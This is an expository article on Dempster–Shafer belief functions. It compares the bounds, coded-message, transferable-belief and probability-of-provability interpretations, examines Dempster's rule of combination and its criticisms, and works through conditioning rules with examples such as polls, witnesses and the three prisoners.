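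Belief functions need a different scale. In Shafer's standard examples, chance determines the meaning of a message rather than the true answer to the question. A sender picks a code at random from a list c₁, …, cₙ, choosing cᵢ with chance pᵢ, and uses it to encode and send a message. The recipient knows the list and the chances, but not which code the sender picked. Decoding the message with cᵢ yields the statement that the true state is in some set Aᵢ. This is Dempster's mapping again, with codes in place of voters. The mass of a set is the total chance of the codes that yield it, and Bel(A) is the total chance of the codes under which the message implies A. If the sender is infallible and the recipient has no other evidence, Bel(A) is how strongly the recipient should believe A.

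Suppose one of three people, a, b or c, broke a window, and the evidence is a coded message. Five codes could have been used, with chances 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and decoding the message with them yields "a", "b", "a or b", "b or c" and "a, b or c" respectively. The masses are the same as in the poll, so the belief in a is again 0.3 and its plausibility is again 0.7, but the masses have a different meaning. In the poll, the 20% of voters who said "a or b" divide in some proportion between the two candidates, and a's true share depends on that proportion. For the window, 0.2 is the chance that the code used makes the message mean "a or b". Only one person broke the window, so this 0.2 does not divide between a and b.

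The comparison relies on the judgment that the recipient can keep using the codes' original chances after seeing the message. Shafer acknowledges that someone could refuse to do this and treat the true message as an unknown quantity in a statistical model, but he doubts that such a model would be much use without other evidence about the message.

Someone who reads belief functions as bounds and someone who reads them in terms of coded messages could accept exactly the same bets and still disagree about whether there was any probability to bound. On both readings, someone who bets on events at the rate Bel(A) can expect at least to break even in the long run. On the bounds reading, the long run consists of bets on outcomes that chance produces, while on the coded-message reading it consists of bets on many different questions, each with its own message.

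### Why Shafer denies that anything is bounded

The branch example is a variant of one in Shafer's 1992 response. Betty says that a tree has fallen on Shafer's car. In Shafer's experience, witnesses like Betty are reliable 90% of the time, so the degree of belief that a tree has fallen is 0.9. The 90% is the frequency of reliable witnesses in his past experience, and none of those witnesses said anything about a tree and a car. Only Betty's statement connects her reliability with the tree, and only on this occasion. Shafer calls such a connection "transitory". The connection between a voter's answer and that voter's ballot is "permanent", because it holds for every voter in the population from which the percentages come.

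Shafer objects that no class of cases or repeatable experiment would give a probability to the event A that a tree has fallen. "There is no P(A)", he writes, so Bel(A) cannot be a lower bound for it. One could invent a story in which Betty reports a fallen tree many times and is right in at least 90% of the cases, but Shafer argues that the story has nothing to do with the evidence. On his view, the core is then a piece of mathematics with no further significance.

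Shafer also doubts that people often know bounds on frequencies, even where frequencies exist. People usually learn about a frequency by sampling, which produces estimates and confidence intervals, not a set that is certain to contain the true distribution. It may also be unclear which frequency is relevant. The burglary rate in Los Angeles, for instance, may be of little use in judging the chance of a burglary at a particular house on a sunny afternoon.

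None of this counts against compatibility in the poll. Shafer accepts that some belief functions rest on permanent connections, and he says that one case, in which a lottery decides the truth, belongs essentially to the domain of probability bounds. So a true probability exists in some cases and not in others, and one cannot tell which from the numbers in the belief function.

### Smets's transferable belief model

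Philippe Smets went further and removed probability from the foundations altogether. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (2000), he objects even to the name "Dempster–Shafer theory", because it covers several models that share little beyond their mathematics. In his model, m(A) is the part of a person's belief that supports A but, for lack of information, supports nothing more specific. This belief is "transferable" because new information can move it to a smaller set.

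Smets argues for this by considering total ignorance. Three sheets of paper, labelled A, B and C, each carry a proposition. Exactly one is true, but you have not seen any of them. By symmetry, you should believe all three to the same degree, α. You also have no reason to believe "A or B" more or less than C, so your belief in "A or B" is α too. But the belief in "A or B" must be at least the sum of the beliefs in A and in B, which is 2α. So α must be 0, which gives the vacuous belief function. No probability satisfies these conditions, since three equal probabilities must each be 1/3, and "A or B" would then have probability 2/3. A Bayesian would reject the step that makes "A or B" no more credible than C, since it covers two of the three sheets. The argument therefore shows what follows from Smets's idea of belief as justified support, but gives someone who doesn't already share that idea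 little reason to adopt it.

The same idea explains Smets's treatment of witnesses. Suppose a witness to a murder, whom you consider 70% reliable, says that the killer is a man, and you previously thought a man and a woman equally likely. A Bayesian calculation gives

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

Smets's answer is 0.7. The other 0.15 in the probability of 0.85 comes from assuming that, if the witness is unreliable, there is an even chance that the killer is a man. Smets would count it only if a random process had selected the killer from a population that was half male. When it is time to act, Smets converts the beliefs into a pignistic probability. Although 0.7 is compatible with 0.85, Smets does not consider it a cautious estimate of 0.85 or of any other probability.

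Shafer thinks this leaves out a standard that people using the theory need for deciding whether some evidence deserves a degree of belief of 0.7 or 0.6. Smets equates degrees of belief with frequencies when the frequencies are known, which provides a scale, but he doesn't use the scale to justify the model's rules. Shafer intends his coded messages to provide a scale and justify the rules.

### The probability of a proof

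Bel(A) can also be the ordinary probability of an event other than A. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, imagines several logical theories, each with its own axioms and its own probability of being the right one. Bel(A) is the total probability of the theories in which A can be proved. In the branch example, one theory has probability 0.8 and includes the axiom that the neighbour's report is true. The other has probability 0.2 and lacks this axiom. Only the first theory contains a proof that a branch has fallen, and neither contains a proof that none has. On this reading, 0.8 is a precise probability, and the gap between belief and plausibility is the probability that A can be neither proved nor disproved.

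Pearl, a computer scientist and critic of belief functions, proposed this reading partly to ask why anyone would want such a number. An engineer testing a circuit wants to know the probability that a component is faulty, not the probability that every other explanation is impossible. Replacing components based on the second probability could be a poor policy. Pearl did find some questions that call for the probability of a proof. If the manager of a construction project knows the chance that each resource will run out, they may ask how likely it is that a design change will become unavoidable. This differs from the probability that the design will change, because the manager might also change it by choice. Years later, an investigator might ask how likely it is that the person in charge must have known about an event.

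Shafer answers Pearl's question by saying that people use belief functions when they cannot construct a convincing probability that A is true, so they are not ignoring a better number. Shafer is also uneasy about the phrase "probability of provability" because it suggests that a proof turns up with a certain frequency. Someone who listens to 90% reliable witnesses throughout life will not find that 90% of them prove that a tree has fallen on the car, since most of them will be talking about something else.

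Enrique Ruspini of SRI International built a model in which Bel(A) is both the probability that A is proven and a lower bound on the probability that A is true. The model gives a joint probability to whether the witness is reliable, what the witness says and what is true. Bel(A) is the probability, given what the witness said, that the statement and the witness's reliability together establish A. Since whatever they establish is true, the probability of A is at least Bel(A). Ruspini and two colleagues, John Lowrance and Thomas Strat, illustrated the model with a statistician who records how often certain evidence proved a claim but not how often the claim was true. Shafer considers most of the probabilities in this model fictional, because nobody has evidence for them. Shafer adds that if somebody did have the evidence, Pearl's question would be hard to answer, because one could calculate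 the probability of A directly.

### The same number from one witness

All these readings give the same number for the branch. On Shafer's and Smets's views, the neighbour's report gives support of 0.8 to "fallen" and none to "not fallen". On Pearl's, the probability of a proof is 0.8. For the reading in terms of bounds, suppose that there is some joint probability for the neighbour's reliability, the report and the branch, and that the chance that the neighbour is reliable, given the report, is 0.8. Let x be the unknown chance that a branch has fallen if the neighbour made the report but is unreliable. Then

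p(fallen, given the report) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × x = 0.8 + 0.2x.

Since x lies between 0 and 1, this probability lies between 0.8 and 1. These are exactly the belief and the plausibility.

The calculation assumes that the chance of reliability is still 0.8 after the householder has heard what the neighbour said. That figure normally comes from experience with witnesses' reports of all kinds, and this particular report may change it. Suppose the householder asks a neighbour of this type on 100 occasions whether a branch has fallen, and one has fallen on 10% of them, whether or not the neighbour is reliable. The 80 reliable neighbours report a branch 8 times and are always right. If the 20 unreliable ones report a branch 40% of the time, whatever has happened, they add another 8 reports, of which 0.8 are correct on average. Only half of the 16 reports come from reliable neighbours, so the chance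 of reliability given a report is 0.5. Since 8.8 of the reports are true, the probability that a branch has fallen given a report is 8.8/16 = 0.55, and a belief of 0.8 is not compatible with it.

The premise holds if reliable and unreliable neighbours are equally likely to make this report. If the unreliable ones report a branch only 10% of the time, they add 2 reports instead of 8. Reliable neighbours then make 8 of the 10 reports, and 8.2 of the 10 are true. The probability is therefore 0.82, and the belief of 0.8 is compatible with it.

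The bounds also depend on what "80% reliable" means. Here, an unreliable report is uninformative but may happen to be true. If the householder instead means that 80% of the neighbour's reports of fallen branches are true and 20% are false, the probability of "fallen" is exactly 0.8. The other 0.2 then belongs to "not fallen", so the plausibility of "fallen" is 0.8 instead of 1.

Shafer argues that if the model included a probability for the tree, no one could ignore it when judging how reliable Betty is, given what she said. Shafer concludes that one should not include such a probability without evidence for it. This is reasonable for a householder who has no idea how often branches fall. A householder who does know has evidence that the simple judgment of 80% leaves out, and would be wrong to treat 0.8 as a lower bound without checking the premise.

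### Where the readings disagree

Smets observes that the models differ mainly when people change their beliefs, and that authors who compare only the initial numbers tend to miss this. A detective story from Shafer's 1981 article shows how large the differences can be. The police trace a burglar to a rooming house, and the evidence justifies a belief of 0.95 that the burglar is one of the five roomers. Two of the roomers then produce airtight alibis.

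If 0.95 measures how far the police can trust the trail to the house, and the alibis have no bearing on the trail, the belief that the burglar is one of the other three roomers is still 0.95. But if 0.95 is only a lower bound on the unknown probability that the burglar is a roomer, the lower bound for the other three drops to 0. The two roomers with alibis might have accounted for all of that probability, and ruling them out would then leave only the possibility of an outsider.

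Someone who prefers bounds can avoid this result by adding assumptions. If the five roomers were equally likely to be the burglar, each had a probability of at least 0.19, and the lower bound for the remaining three becomes 0.57/0.62, or about 0.92. But this figure depends on the number of alibis. If nineteen of twenty roomers had alibis, the lower bound for the last one would be about 0.49, while Shafer's belief would still be 0.95. Shafer counts this dependence on prior chances against the theory of bounds, but it could equally count in its favour, since nineteen alibis out of twenty might well make a detective doubt that the trail was sound. Keeping the belief at 0.95 means judging that the alibis should not raise that doubt.

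Halpern and Fagin (1992), in *Two Views of Belief*, argue that both readings are sound and that many of the known problems with belief functions come from mixing them. On one view, a belief function is a generalized probability. Some events have known probabilities, and the belief in any other event is the largest known probability of an event that guarantees it. The householder knows that the neighbour is reliable with probability 0.8. If the neighbour is reliable, a branch has fallen, so the householder believes to degree 0.8 that one has. On the other view, a belief function represents evidence, which turns one probability into another.

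The neighbour's report illustrates the second view. If the householder previously gave a fallen branch a probability of 0.5, combining this with the report by Dempster's rule gives about 0.83. If the earlier probability was 0.1, the result is about 0.36. The 100 occasions would give the same 0.36 if unreliable neighbours always reported a branch, since there would then be 28 reports, 10 of them true. The belief of 0.8 is the same in both cases, but it is not a lower bound on the householder's final probability. Shafer would not accept this view as a complete account of evidence, because it requires an earlier probability, and Shafer denies that there always is one.

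Halpern and Fagin conclude that updating a belief function makes sense if it is a generalized probability, and that combining two belief functions by a rule such as Dempster's makes sense only if they represent evidence. Pearl makes a similar complaint about bounds, that the set of probabilities for a combination under Dempster's rule has no natural relation to the sets for the original two functions. Suppose a second neighbour, also 80% reliable and independent of the first, reports the same fallen branch. If the reports are treated as evidence, together they give a belief of 0.96, because the chance that both neighbours are unreliable is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But if each report only establishes that the probability of a fallen branch is at least 0.8, the two together establish no more than that.

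## Dempster's rule of combination

Dempster proposed his rule of combination in 1967 to combine sources of information. The rule turns two mass functions into one, assuming that their sources are independent. Applied to the two neighbours' reports, it gives a belief of 0.96.

### The rule step by step

Let m₁ and m₂ be mass functions on the same set of states.

1. Take every pair of focal sets, B from m₁ and C from m₂, and multiply their masses.
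2. Give the product m₁(B) m₂(C) to the intersection B ∩ C.
3. Add up the products of the pairs that have no state in common. This total is the conflict, k. Discard it.
4. Divide the remaining masses by 1 − k, so that they sum to 1 again.

For a non-empty event A, the combined mass is therefore

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) / (1 − k), summed over all B and C with B ∩ C = A.

If k = 1, no mass remains to rescale, so the rule gives no result. The rule assumes independence in its first step. Many joint masses have the right row and column totals, but the rule always uses the one in which the first source's focal set is independent of the second's.

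Several sources can be combined in any order with the same result, which follows from a formula Smets gives. The commonality of an event A is the total mass of the focal sets that contain A. Before rescaling, the combined commonality of A is the product of its commonalities under m₁ and m₂, because B ∩ C contains A exactly when B and C both do. Combining a belief function with the vacuous one leaves it unchanged, but combining it with itself usually changes it.

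### Two witnesses

The rule is plainly right for two neighbours who both report a fallen branch, if each is reliable with a chance of 0.8 and the reliability of one has nothing to do with that of the other. There are four cases:

| First neighbour | Second neighbour | Chance | What the reports establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | reliable | 0.64 | a branch has fallen |
| reliable | unreliable | 0.16 | a branch has fallen |
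| unreliable | reliable | 0.16 | a branch has fallen |
| unreliable | unreliable | 0.04 | nothing |

One reliable neighbour is enough, so the belief in a fallen branch is 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.96. Shafer traces this calculation, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), to a 1699 article by George Hooper. Hooper had a different rule for hearsay. If the second neighbour says only that the first one reported a branch, both must be reliable to establish that a branch fell, and the belief is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

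Rescaling matters when the neighbours disagree. Suppose the second one says that no branch has fallen. They cannot both be reliable, so the case in which both are, with chance 0.64, is eliminated. The other three cases have chances of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.36, gives a belief of 4/9 that a branch has fallen and 4/9 that none has, with 1/9 uncommitted. Pearl describes the result as the conditional probability that the evidence proves an event, given that the two pieces of evidence do not contradict each other.

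### Independent evidence

In his 1976 book, Shafer requires "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", though these may still agree. Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, imagines three sources on the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910: the previous day's forecast, a postcard sent from the town, and a photograph in a journal. All three may indicate sunshine, and may even lead to identical belief functions, but they are still distinct. Two X-rays of one patient taken in the same session are not distinct, because the second only repeats the first, but an X-ray and a laboratory test could be.

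Counting evidence twice exaggerates its strength. Smets describes two people who have each listened to two witnesses, one of whom they share. If all three witnesses are 80% reliable and report that a branch has fallen, each listener believes this to degree 0.96. Combining the listeners' beliefs with Dempster's rule gives 1 − 0.04² = 0.9984, but three witnesses justify only 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

The error can be much larger. If a newspaper combines the poll of the five answers with a copy of the same poll, the conflict is 0.18. The belief in a rises from 0.3 to about 0.40, and the plausibility of c falls from 0.4 to about 0.20, although nobody has asked the voters anything new. For this reason, Cattaneo warns that the rule can be hazardous when independence is doubtful.

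The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory has machinery for deciding whether data are independent, while Shafer offered only intuition. Shafer replied that Bayesians also rely on intuition to decide whether to use that machinery for a given problem. That is true, but Bayesian theory still has an advantage, because someone with joint frequencies can check them for independence, which is impossible with two mass functions alone.

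### Two correct polls and a false conclusion

Combining the first poll with g, the poll that asked voters only about a, gives these products:

| First poll | "yes" to a (0.45) | "no" to a (0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| a (0.3) | 0.135 on a | 0.165 discarded |
| b (0.1) | 0.045 discarded | 0.055 on b |
| a or b (0.2) | 0.09 on a | 0.11 on b |
| b or c (0.2) | 0.09 discarded | 0.11 on bc |
| nothing (0.2) | 0.09 on a | 0.11 on bc |

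The conflict is 0.165 + 0.045 + 0.09 = 0.30, although the polls are compatible and their least possible conflict is 0. Dividing the remaining masses by 0.7 gives 0.45 to a, about 0.236 to b and about 0.314 to bc.

Suppose the votes are counted and a has 45%, b 20% and c 35%. These shares agree with g. They also meet every minimum in the first poll, since a and b together have 65% and b and c together have 55%. But the combination gives b at least 23.6% and c at most 31.4%, so it excludes the true shares even though both polls were correct.

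Multiplying the percentages assumes that a voter's answer to one pollster is independent of the answer to the other. The published percentages don't support this assumption, and it can't be true because the voters are honest. It would mean that 16.5% of the electorate named a to the first pollster and then told the second that they would not vote for a. Rescaling removes these nonexistent voters but distorts the rest of the table. The row for "a" now totals 0.135/0.7, or about 19% of the electorate, although 30% gave that answer.

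The combination keeps a at 45% only because a and bc happen to have the same plausibility in the first poll. Suppose that half of the silent voters had named a instead. The first poll would then put 0.4 on a and 0.1 on S, and it would still be compatible with g. But the combination would assign a exactly 0.315/0.645, or about 48.8%, even though every voter answered the second pollster and exactly 45% said yes. The rule would then exclude every share that both polls allow.

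The rule can give wrong results even without rescaling. The two polls that together limit every candidate to half the vote never conflict, so the rule discards nothing. But it treats the voters who rule out c in one poll as splitting evenly between ruling out a and ruling out b in the other. Its result therefore wrongly guarantees a and b a quarter of the votes each.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to the rule is an example by Lotfi Zadeh, which Daniel restates. Two doctors examine the same patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to contusion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour, and the product of their masses for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Rescaling turns this into 1, so the rule treats the tumour as certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

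Both doctors put all their mass on single diseases, so their opinions are ordinary additive probabilities. Each is compatible only with itself, and the two differ, so no true probability is compatible with both. If the opinions are claims about how often patients with these symptoms have each disease, at least one doctor is wrong. A better joint mass would not help much, because any joint mass gives a conflict of at least 0.99. On the bounds reading, there is therefore nothing to combine, so the example does not show the rule losing a true probability that both sources allow.

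Daniel defends the result for anyone who treats the opinions as independent and wholly reliable evidence. The first doctor rules out meningitis and the second rules out contusion, so if both are right about what they exclude, only the tumour remains. Bayes's theorem also gives the tumour probability 1 if the three diseases have equal prior probabilities and the doctors' numbers are the relative likelihoods of two independent findings.

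The defence depends on taking the zeros literally. If each doctor moved one percentage point from the favoured disease to the set of all three, the tumour would drop from certainty to 0.015, and contusion and meningitis would each get 0.49. A rule this sensitive to small changes is dangerous with hastily chosen numbers, even if both outputs follow correctly from the inputs.

When one of the doctors may be unreliable, Daniel turns to other rules. Ronald Yager's rule assigns the conflicting mass of 0.9999 to the set of all three diseases, leaving it uncommitted. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule assigns each conflicting product to the union of its two sets, so 0.9801 goes to "contusion or meningitis". That is a sensible summary if the disagreement probably means one doctor has made a mistake.

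### Pearl's criticism

In the title of Pearl's 1990 paper, *Reasoning with Belief Functions: An Analysis of Compatibility*, "compatibility" means how well belief functions suit various tasks, not Chateauneuf's relation. The two polls support Pearl's complaint that Dempster's rule has no natural meaning when beliefs are read as bounds on a probability. Reading beliefs as probabilities of a proof gives the rule a clear meaning, but raises the question of when one may discard the conflict.

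Pearl's answer depends on the task. In diagnosis, it is reasonable to discard a contradiction because it cannot be true, but people seldom need the probability of a proof. The manager of the construction project may need that probability, but in that case a contradiction means that shortages make it impossible to meet all the constraints. This can happen, so discarding the contradiction would hide the risk. Only the investigator who looks back years later, knowing that the project met its constraints, can both use the probability and discard the contradiction.

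Another criticism is that combining general rules that have exceptions can produce a belief that is too low. Suppose an express train is on time with a certainty of 0.9, and any other train with a certainty of 0.7. A passenger who doesn't know which kind is coming should be at least 70% confident that it will be on time. Expert systems commonly turned each such rule into a belief function. The first rule puts 0.9 on "not an express, or on time", the second puts 0.7 on "an express, or on time", and the remaining mass of each stays on the set of all possibilities. Dempster's rule then gives a belief of only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because both rules are needed to prove that an unidentified train is on time.

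More detailed knowledge makes the problem worse. In one of Pearl's examples, dividing one of two groups into four subgroups, with rules of strength 0.999, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, lowers the belief to 0.0575.

Pearl also doubts that the rule is needed when a Bayesian prior is available. Only the plausibilities of the single states then affect the final probabilities, and one can multiply them directly. A neighbour's report has plausibility 1 for "fallen" and 0.2 for "not fallen", a ratio of 5 to 1. Two independent reports together have a ratio of 25 to 1. If the prior odds of a fallen branch are 1 to 9, the final odds are 25 to 9, or a probability of about 0.74. Two belief functions with different focal sets can have the same ratios, in which case they lead to the same final probabilities.

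### The replies

Shafer replied that the rule is for pooling independent evidence, which is a different problem from combining bounds on one frequency. His justification again uses coded messages. Two people each choose a true message, and a third encodes the messages with two codes drawn independently. The two people must not know the codes when they choose, because otherwise they could choose misleading messages.

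The broken window example shows how combining coded messages differs from combining polls. The message about the window has the same masses as the first poll. Suppose that a second message means "a" with chance 0.45 and "b or c" with chance 0.55. The numbers are exactly those in the table of products, but now each step is justified. The chance of drawing each pair of codes is a product because the draws are independent. Some pairs would make the two messages contradict each other. Since both messages are true, the encoder cannot have used those pairs, so the recipient is right to discard their total chance of 0.30. The final belief in b, about 0.236, is the chance that the messages together prove that b broke the window. Unlike the polls, this example has no 20% share for the belief to contradict.

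Shafer's account rules out combining the two polls by Dempster's rule. He says the rule is inappropriate when more than one of the belief functions rests on a "permanent" connection, as those from both polls do. Independent random draws can determine the codes of two messages, but if two such draws each partly determine the same vote, they may contradict each other.

In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl objected that this distinction was new to the literature and hard to test. Even a witness's report has a permanent element, since an unreliable witness is compatible with a fallen tree whatever the witness says. Pearl asked Shafer for a precise test that would exclude the bad cases but not practical uses. For the polls the distinction is clear enough, because both sets of percentages describe the same people's votes. But Pearl is right that it burdens the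 user, who cannot tell from the mass functions whether the rule applies.

Smets agreed that using the rule blindly is dangerous, and later blamed uncritical use of it for most of the errors in the literature. His own justification, which does not mention probability, requires that new evidence only move mass from sets to their subsets, that the order of the evidence not matter, and that learning for certain that an event has occurred be a special case. He reports that Dempster's rule produces the largest family of changes with these properties.

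Smets also omits the rescaling and leaves the conflict on the empty set, as a measure of how far the sources disagree. Combining the opinions of Zadeh's doctors then puts 0.9999 on the empty set and 0.0001 on the tumour, which signals strong disagreement instead of supporting a diagnosis. But this version does not produce bounds on vote shares either. For the two polls, the plausibility of a is 0.315, which is below the 45% of the electorate who have said they will vote for a.

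The replies answer the objection based on the polls if belief functions measure evidence, but not if they are bounds on a true probability. Anyone who reads them as bounds should keep the intersection of the two cores instead of using the rule. The criticism about general rules is harder to answer. Smets treated it as a problem about poorly known probabilities, which his model was never meant to handle. His position is consistent, but as Pearl points out, it means the model cannot handle a great deal of ordinary knowledge.

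Even with two witnesses, 0.96 may not be a lower bound on the true probability. In criticising Ruspini's model, Shafer asks how the event that one witness is reliable and reports a fallen tree could be independent of the same event for another witness, when both depend on whether a tree fell. Suppose that a branch has fallen on 1,000 of 10,000 occasions, and that unreliable neighbours report one 40% of the time, whether or not one has fallen. A neighbour then reports a branch with probability 0.88 if one has fallen and 0.08 if none has. Both neighbours report one on about 774 of the 1,000 occasions with a branch and on about 58 of the 9,000 without. Given both reports, the probability of a fallen branch is 774/832, or about 0.93, so 0.96 is too high a lower bound for a householder who knows these frequencies.

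## Learning that an event has occurred

Suppose someone draws a voter at random from the town and learns only that this voter did not choose c. If the true shares are 50% for a, 30% for b and 20% for c, the chance that the voter chose a is now 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. In general, learning that an event B has occurred changes the probability of A from p(A) to the conditional probability

p(A|B) = p(A ∩ B) / p(B).

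Someone who has only the poll doesn't know the true probability p, so they have to update the belief function instead. If the belief function was compatible with p before they learned that the event occurred, the updated one should be compatible with p conditional on the event. Only one of the two main rules for updating belief functions guarantees this.

### Two ways to condition

Dempster conditioning treats the news as a second source that puts all its mass on B, and combines it with the belief function by Dempster's rule. Each focal set shrinks to the part of it that lies in B. Focal sets with no state in B drop out, and dividing by Pl(B) makes the remaining masses sum to 1. The result, written Bel(A‖B), satisfies

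Pl(A‖B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / Pl(B),

Bel(A‖B) = (Bel(A ∪ not B) − Bel(not B)) / (1 − Bel(not B)).

In the poll, B is ab. The mass on bc moves to b and the mass on S moves to ab, which gives 0.3 on a, 0.3 on b and 0.4 on ab. The chance that the voter chose a is then between 0.3 and 0.7.

Generalised Bayesian conditioning applies ordinary conditioning to every probability in the core and reports the smallest and largest results. Fagin and Halpern give the formulas, in which B∖A is the part of B outside A:

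Bel(A|B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / (Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(B∖A)),

Pl(A|B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / (Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(B∖A)).

Bel(B) must be above zero, because otherwise some member of the core gives B probability zero and cannot be conditioned on it. For the poll, the lower limit for a is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3 and the upper limit is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875.

The two rules give different upper limits, and Dempster conditioning's limit is too low for the voter in the poll. The shares (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) are compatible with the answers, and with these shares, the proportion choosing a among voters who did not choose c is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Dempster conditioning excludes this figure, so it can turn a compatible belief function into an incompatible one.

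### Why the generalised bounds are exact

The conditional probability of A is

p(A|B) = p(A ∩ B) / (p(A ∩ B) + p(B∖A)).

The conditional probability p(A|B) rises with p(A ∩ B) and falls as p(B∖A) rises. For any p in the core, p(A ∩ B) is at least Bel(A ∩ B) and p(B∖A) is at most Pl(B∖A), so p(A|B) is at least Bel(A ∩ B) / (Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(B∖A)).

To reach this value, a single member p of the core must satisfy both p(A ∩ B) = Bel(A ∩ B) and p(B∖A) = Pl(B∖A). We can construct such a p by allocating the mass of each focal set to one of its states. If the set overlaps B∖A, all its mass goes to a state in B∖A. Any other focal set either lies inside A ∩ B, where its mass must stay, or contains a state outside B, where we can put its mass. This allocation satisfies both equalities. Exchanging A and "not A" gives the upper limit. Any narrower interval would therefore exclude a conditional probability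 given by some compatible p.

The formula is older than Fagin and Halpern's paper. *Approximate Deduction in Single Evidential Bodies* (Ruspini, 2013), which dates from the 1980s, gives the same lower bound and describes Dempster conditioning as the "optimistic" case. Ruspini also pointed out to Fagin and Halpern that the formula was already in Dempster's 1967 article.

Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *Comment*, extend the argument to capacities of order 2. They use Chateauneuf and Jaffray's result that, when events are nested, one member of the core attains all their lower bounds together. They also describe Dempster conditioning as conditioning only those members of the core that give B its highest possible probability, Pl(B), which is why the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler call it the maximum likelihood update. In the poll, Pl(ab) is 1, so Dempster conditioning keeps only the shares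 in which nobody votes for c, even though learning that one voter did not choose c is very weak evidence that nobody did.

The rules agree if each focal set lies entirely inside or entirely outside B, because all members of the core then give B the same probability.

In 1977, Suppes and Zanotti proposed the geometric rule, which makes the opposite selection, keeping only the focal sets that lie entirely inside B. This amounts to conditioning the probabilities that give B its lowest value. For the poll, it puts a between 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017, published in *Statistical Science* in 2021), Gong and Meng show that the intervals from Dempster conditioning and the geometric rule always lie inside the interval from the generalised rule.

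### The three prisoners

A fair lottery has picked one of three prisoners, Adam, Ben and Carl, for a pardon, and the other two will die. The jailer knows the result. Adam argues that at least one of Ben and Carl will die, so the jailer can name one who will without telling Adam anything about his own chances. The jailer accepts this and truthfully says that Ben will die. Adam is pleased, because the pardon must go to him or Carl, and his chance seems to have risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

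A state here has to record both who gets the pardon and whom the jailer names:

| Pardon | Name the jailer can give | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Ben or Carl | 1/3 |
| Ben | Carl | 1/3 |
| Carl | Ben | 1/3 |

The first row is a focal set with two states, because Adam does not know how the jailer chooses when he could truthfully name either Ben or Carl. The event "Adam gets the pardon and the jailer names Ben" therefore has belief 0 and plausibility 1/3. The event "Carl gets the pardon and the jailer names Ben" has probability exactly 1/3. After the jailer names Ben, the generalised rule puts Adam's chance between 0/(0 + 1/3) = 0 and (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. Under Dempster conditioning, Adam's pardon and Carl's pardon each have plausibility (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, so Adam's chance is exactly 1/2.

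The jailer's habits explain the difference. Let α be the probability that the jailer names Ben if Adam has the pardon. Then the probability of Adam's pardon, given that the jailer names Ben, is

(α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α / (1 + α).

The usual Bayesian answer assumes that the jailer would choose at random, so α is 1/2 and Adam's chance is still 1/3. As α goes from 0 to 1, Adam's chance goes from 0 to 1/2, which is the generalised interval. Dempster conditioning is right only if α is 1, meaning that the jailer names Ben whenever possible. The geometric rule gives Adam a chance of 0, which is right only if α is 0.

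If the jailer had named Carl, Dempster conditioning would also have raised Adam's chance to 1/2. But the jailer cannot always name Ben and also always name Carl. A gambler who relies on this rule can accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Before the jailer answers, the gambler pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Adam dies, which seems worth about 67 cents. After the answer, whichever name it is, the gambler pays 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Adam lives, which now seems worth 50 cents. Exactly one ticket pays, so the gambler has spent $1.05 to receive $1. Gong and Meng call this a sure loss. The geometric rule also leads to one, with the bets reversed.

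The generalised rule cannot raise the lower bound on A's probability both when B occurs and when it doesn't, let alone raise it above the old upper bound in both cases. Suppose every p in the core gives A a probability of at least s if B occurs and at least s if it doesn't. Then p(A) is a weighted average of these two probabilities, so it is also at least s, and so is the old lower bound, Bel(A).

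Some decisions don't depend on the choice of rule. In a version of the Monty Hall problem, Gong and Meng ask whether Adam should swap places with Carl after the jailer names Ben. Under all three rules, Adam's chance is at most 1/2 and Carl's is at least 1/2, so swapping cannot lower Adam's chance.

### What the updated belief function forgets

Lower bounds over a set of probabilities do not always form a belief function, but Fagin and Halpern proved that the generalised update always does. Their proof is long, and a shorter one uses a random experiment.

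Draw focal sets that overlap B, one after another, with probabilities in proportion to their masses. Keep the part of each set that lies in B, and stop as soon as a set lies entirely inside B. Let U be the union of the parts. On each draw, let s be the probability of a set inside A ∩ B, and let r be the probability of a set that extends outside B but whose part in B lies inside A. Then U lies inside A if some number of draws of probability r precede one of probability s, so

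P(U ⊆ A) = s + rs + r²s + … = s / (1 − r).

Multiplying the top and bottom by Pl(B) gives Bel(A ∩ B) on the top and Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(B∖A) on the bottom, because every draw not counted in r is either a set inside A ∩ B or one that overlaps B∖A. The generalised formula is therefore the probability that a random set lies inside A, and every such function is a belief function. For the poll, the new masses are 0.3 on a, 0.125 on b and 0.575 on ab.

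The update can still lose information. In 1992, Jaffray derived a formula for the new masses and found that the core of the updated function can contain probabilities besides the conditioned ones. The two sets coincide only under strict conditions, and they can differ only if B has at least three states. Suppose there are four candidates, a, b, c and d, and a third of the voters say "a", a third say "b or d" and a third say "c or d". Among voters who did not choose d, b cannot have more votes than a, because a has a third of all votes and b has at most a third. But the generalised rule guarantees only that a has at least 1/3 of the votes in this group and that b and c have at most 1/2 each. Shares of 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c satisfy these bounds, although they put b ahead of a.

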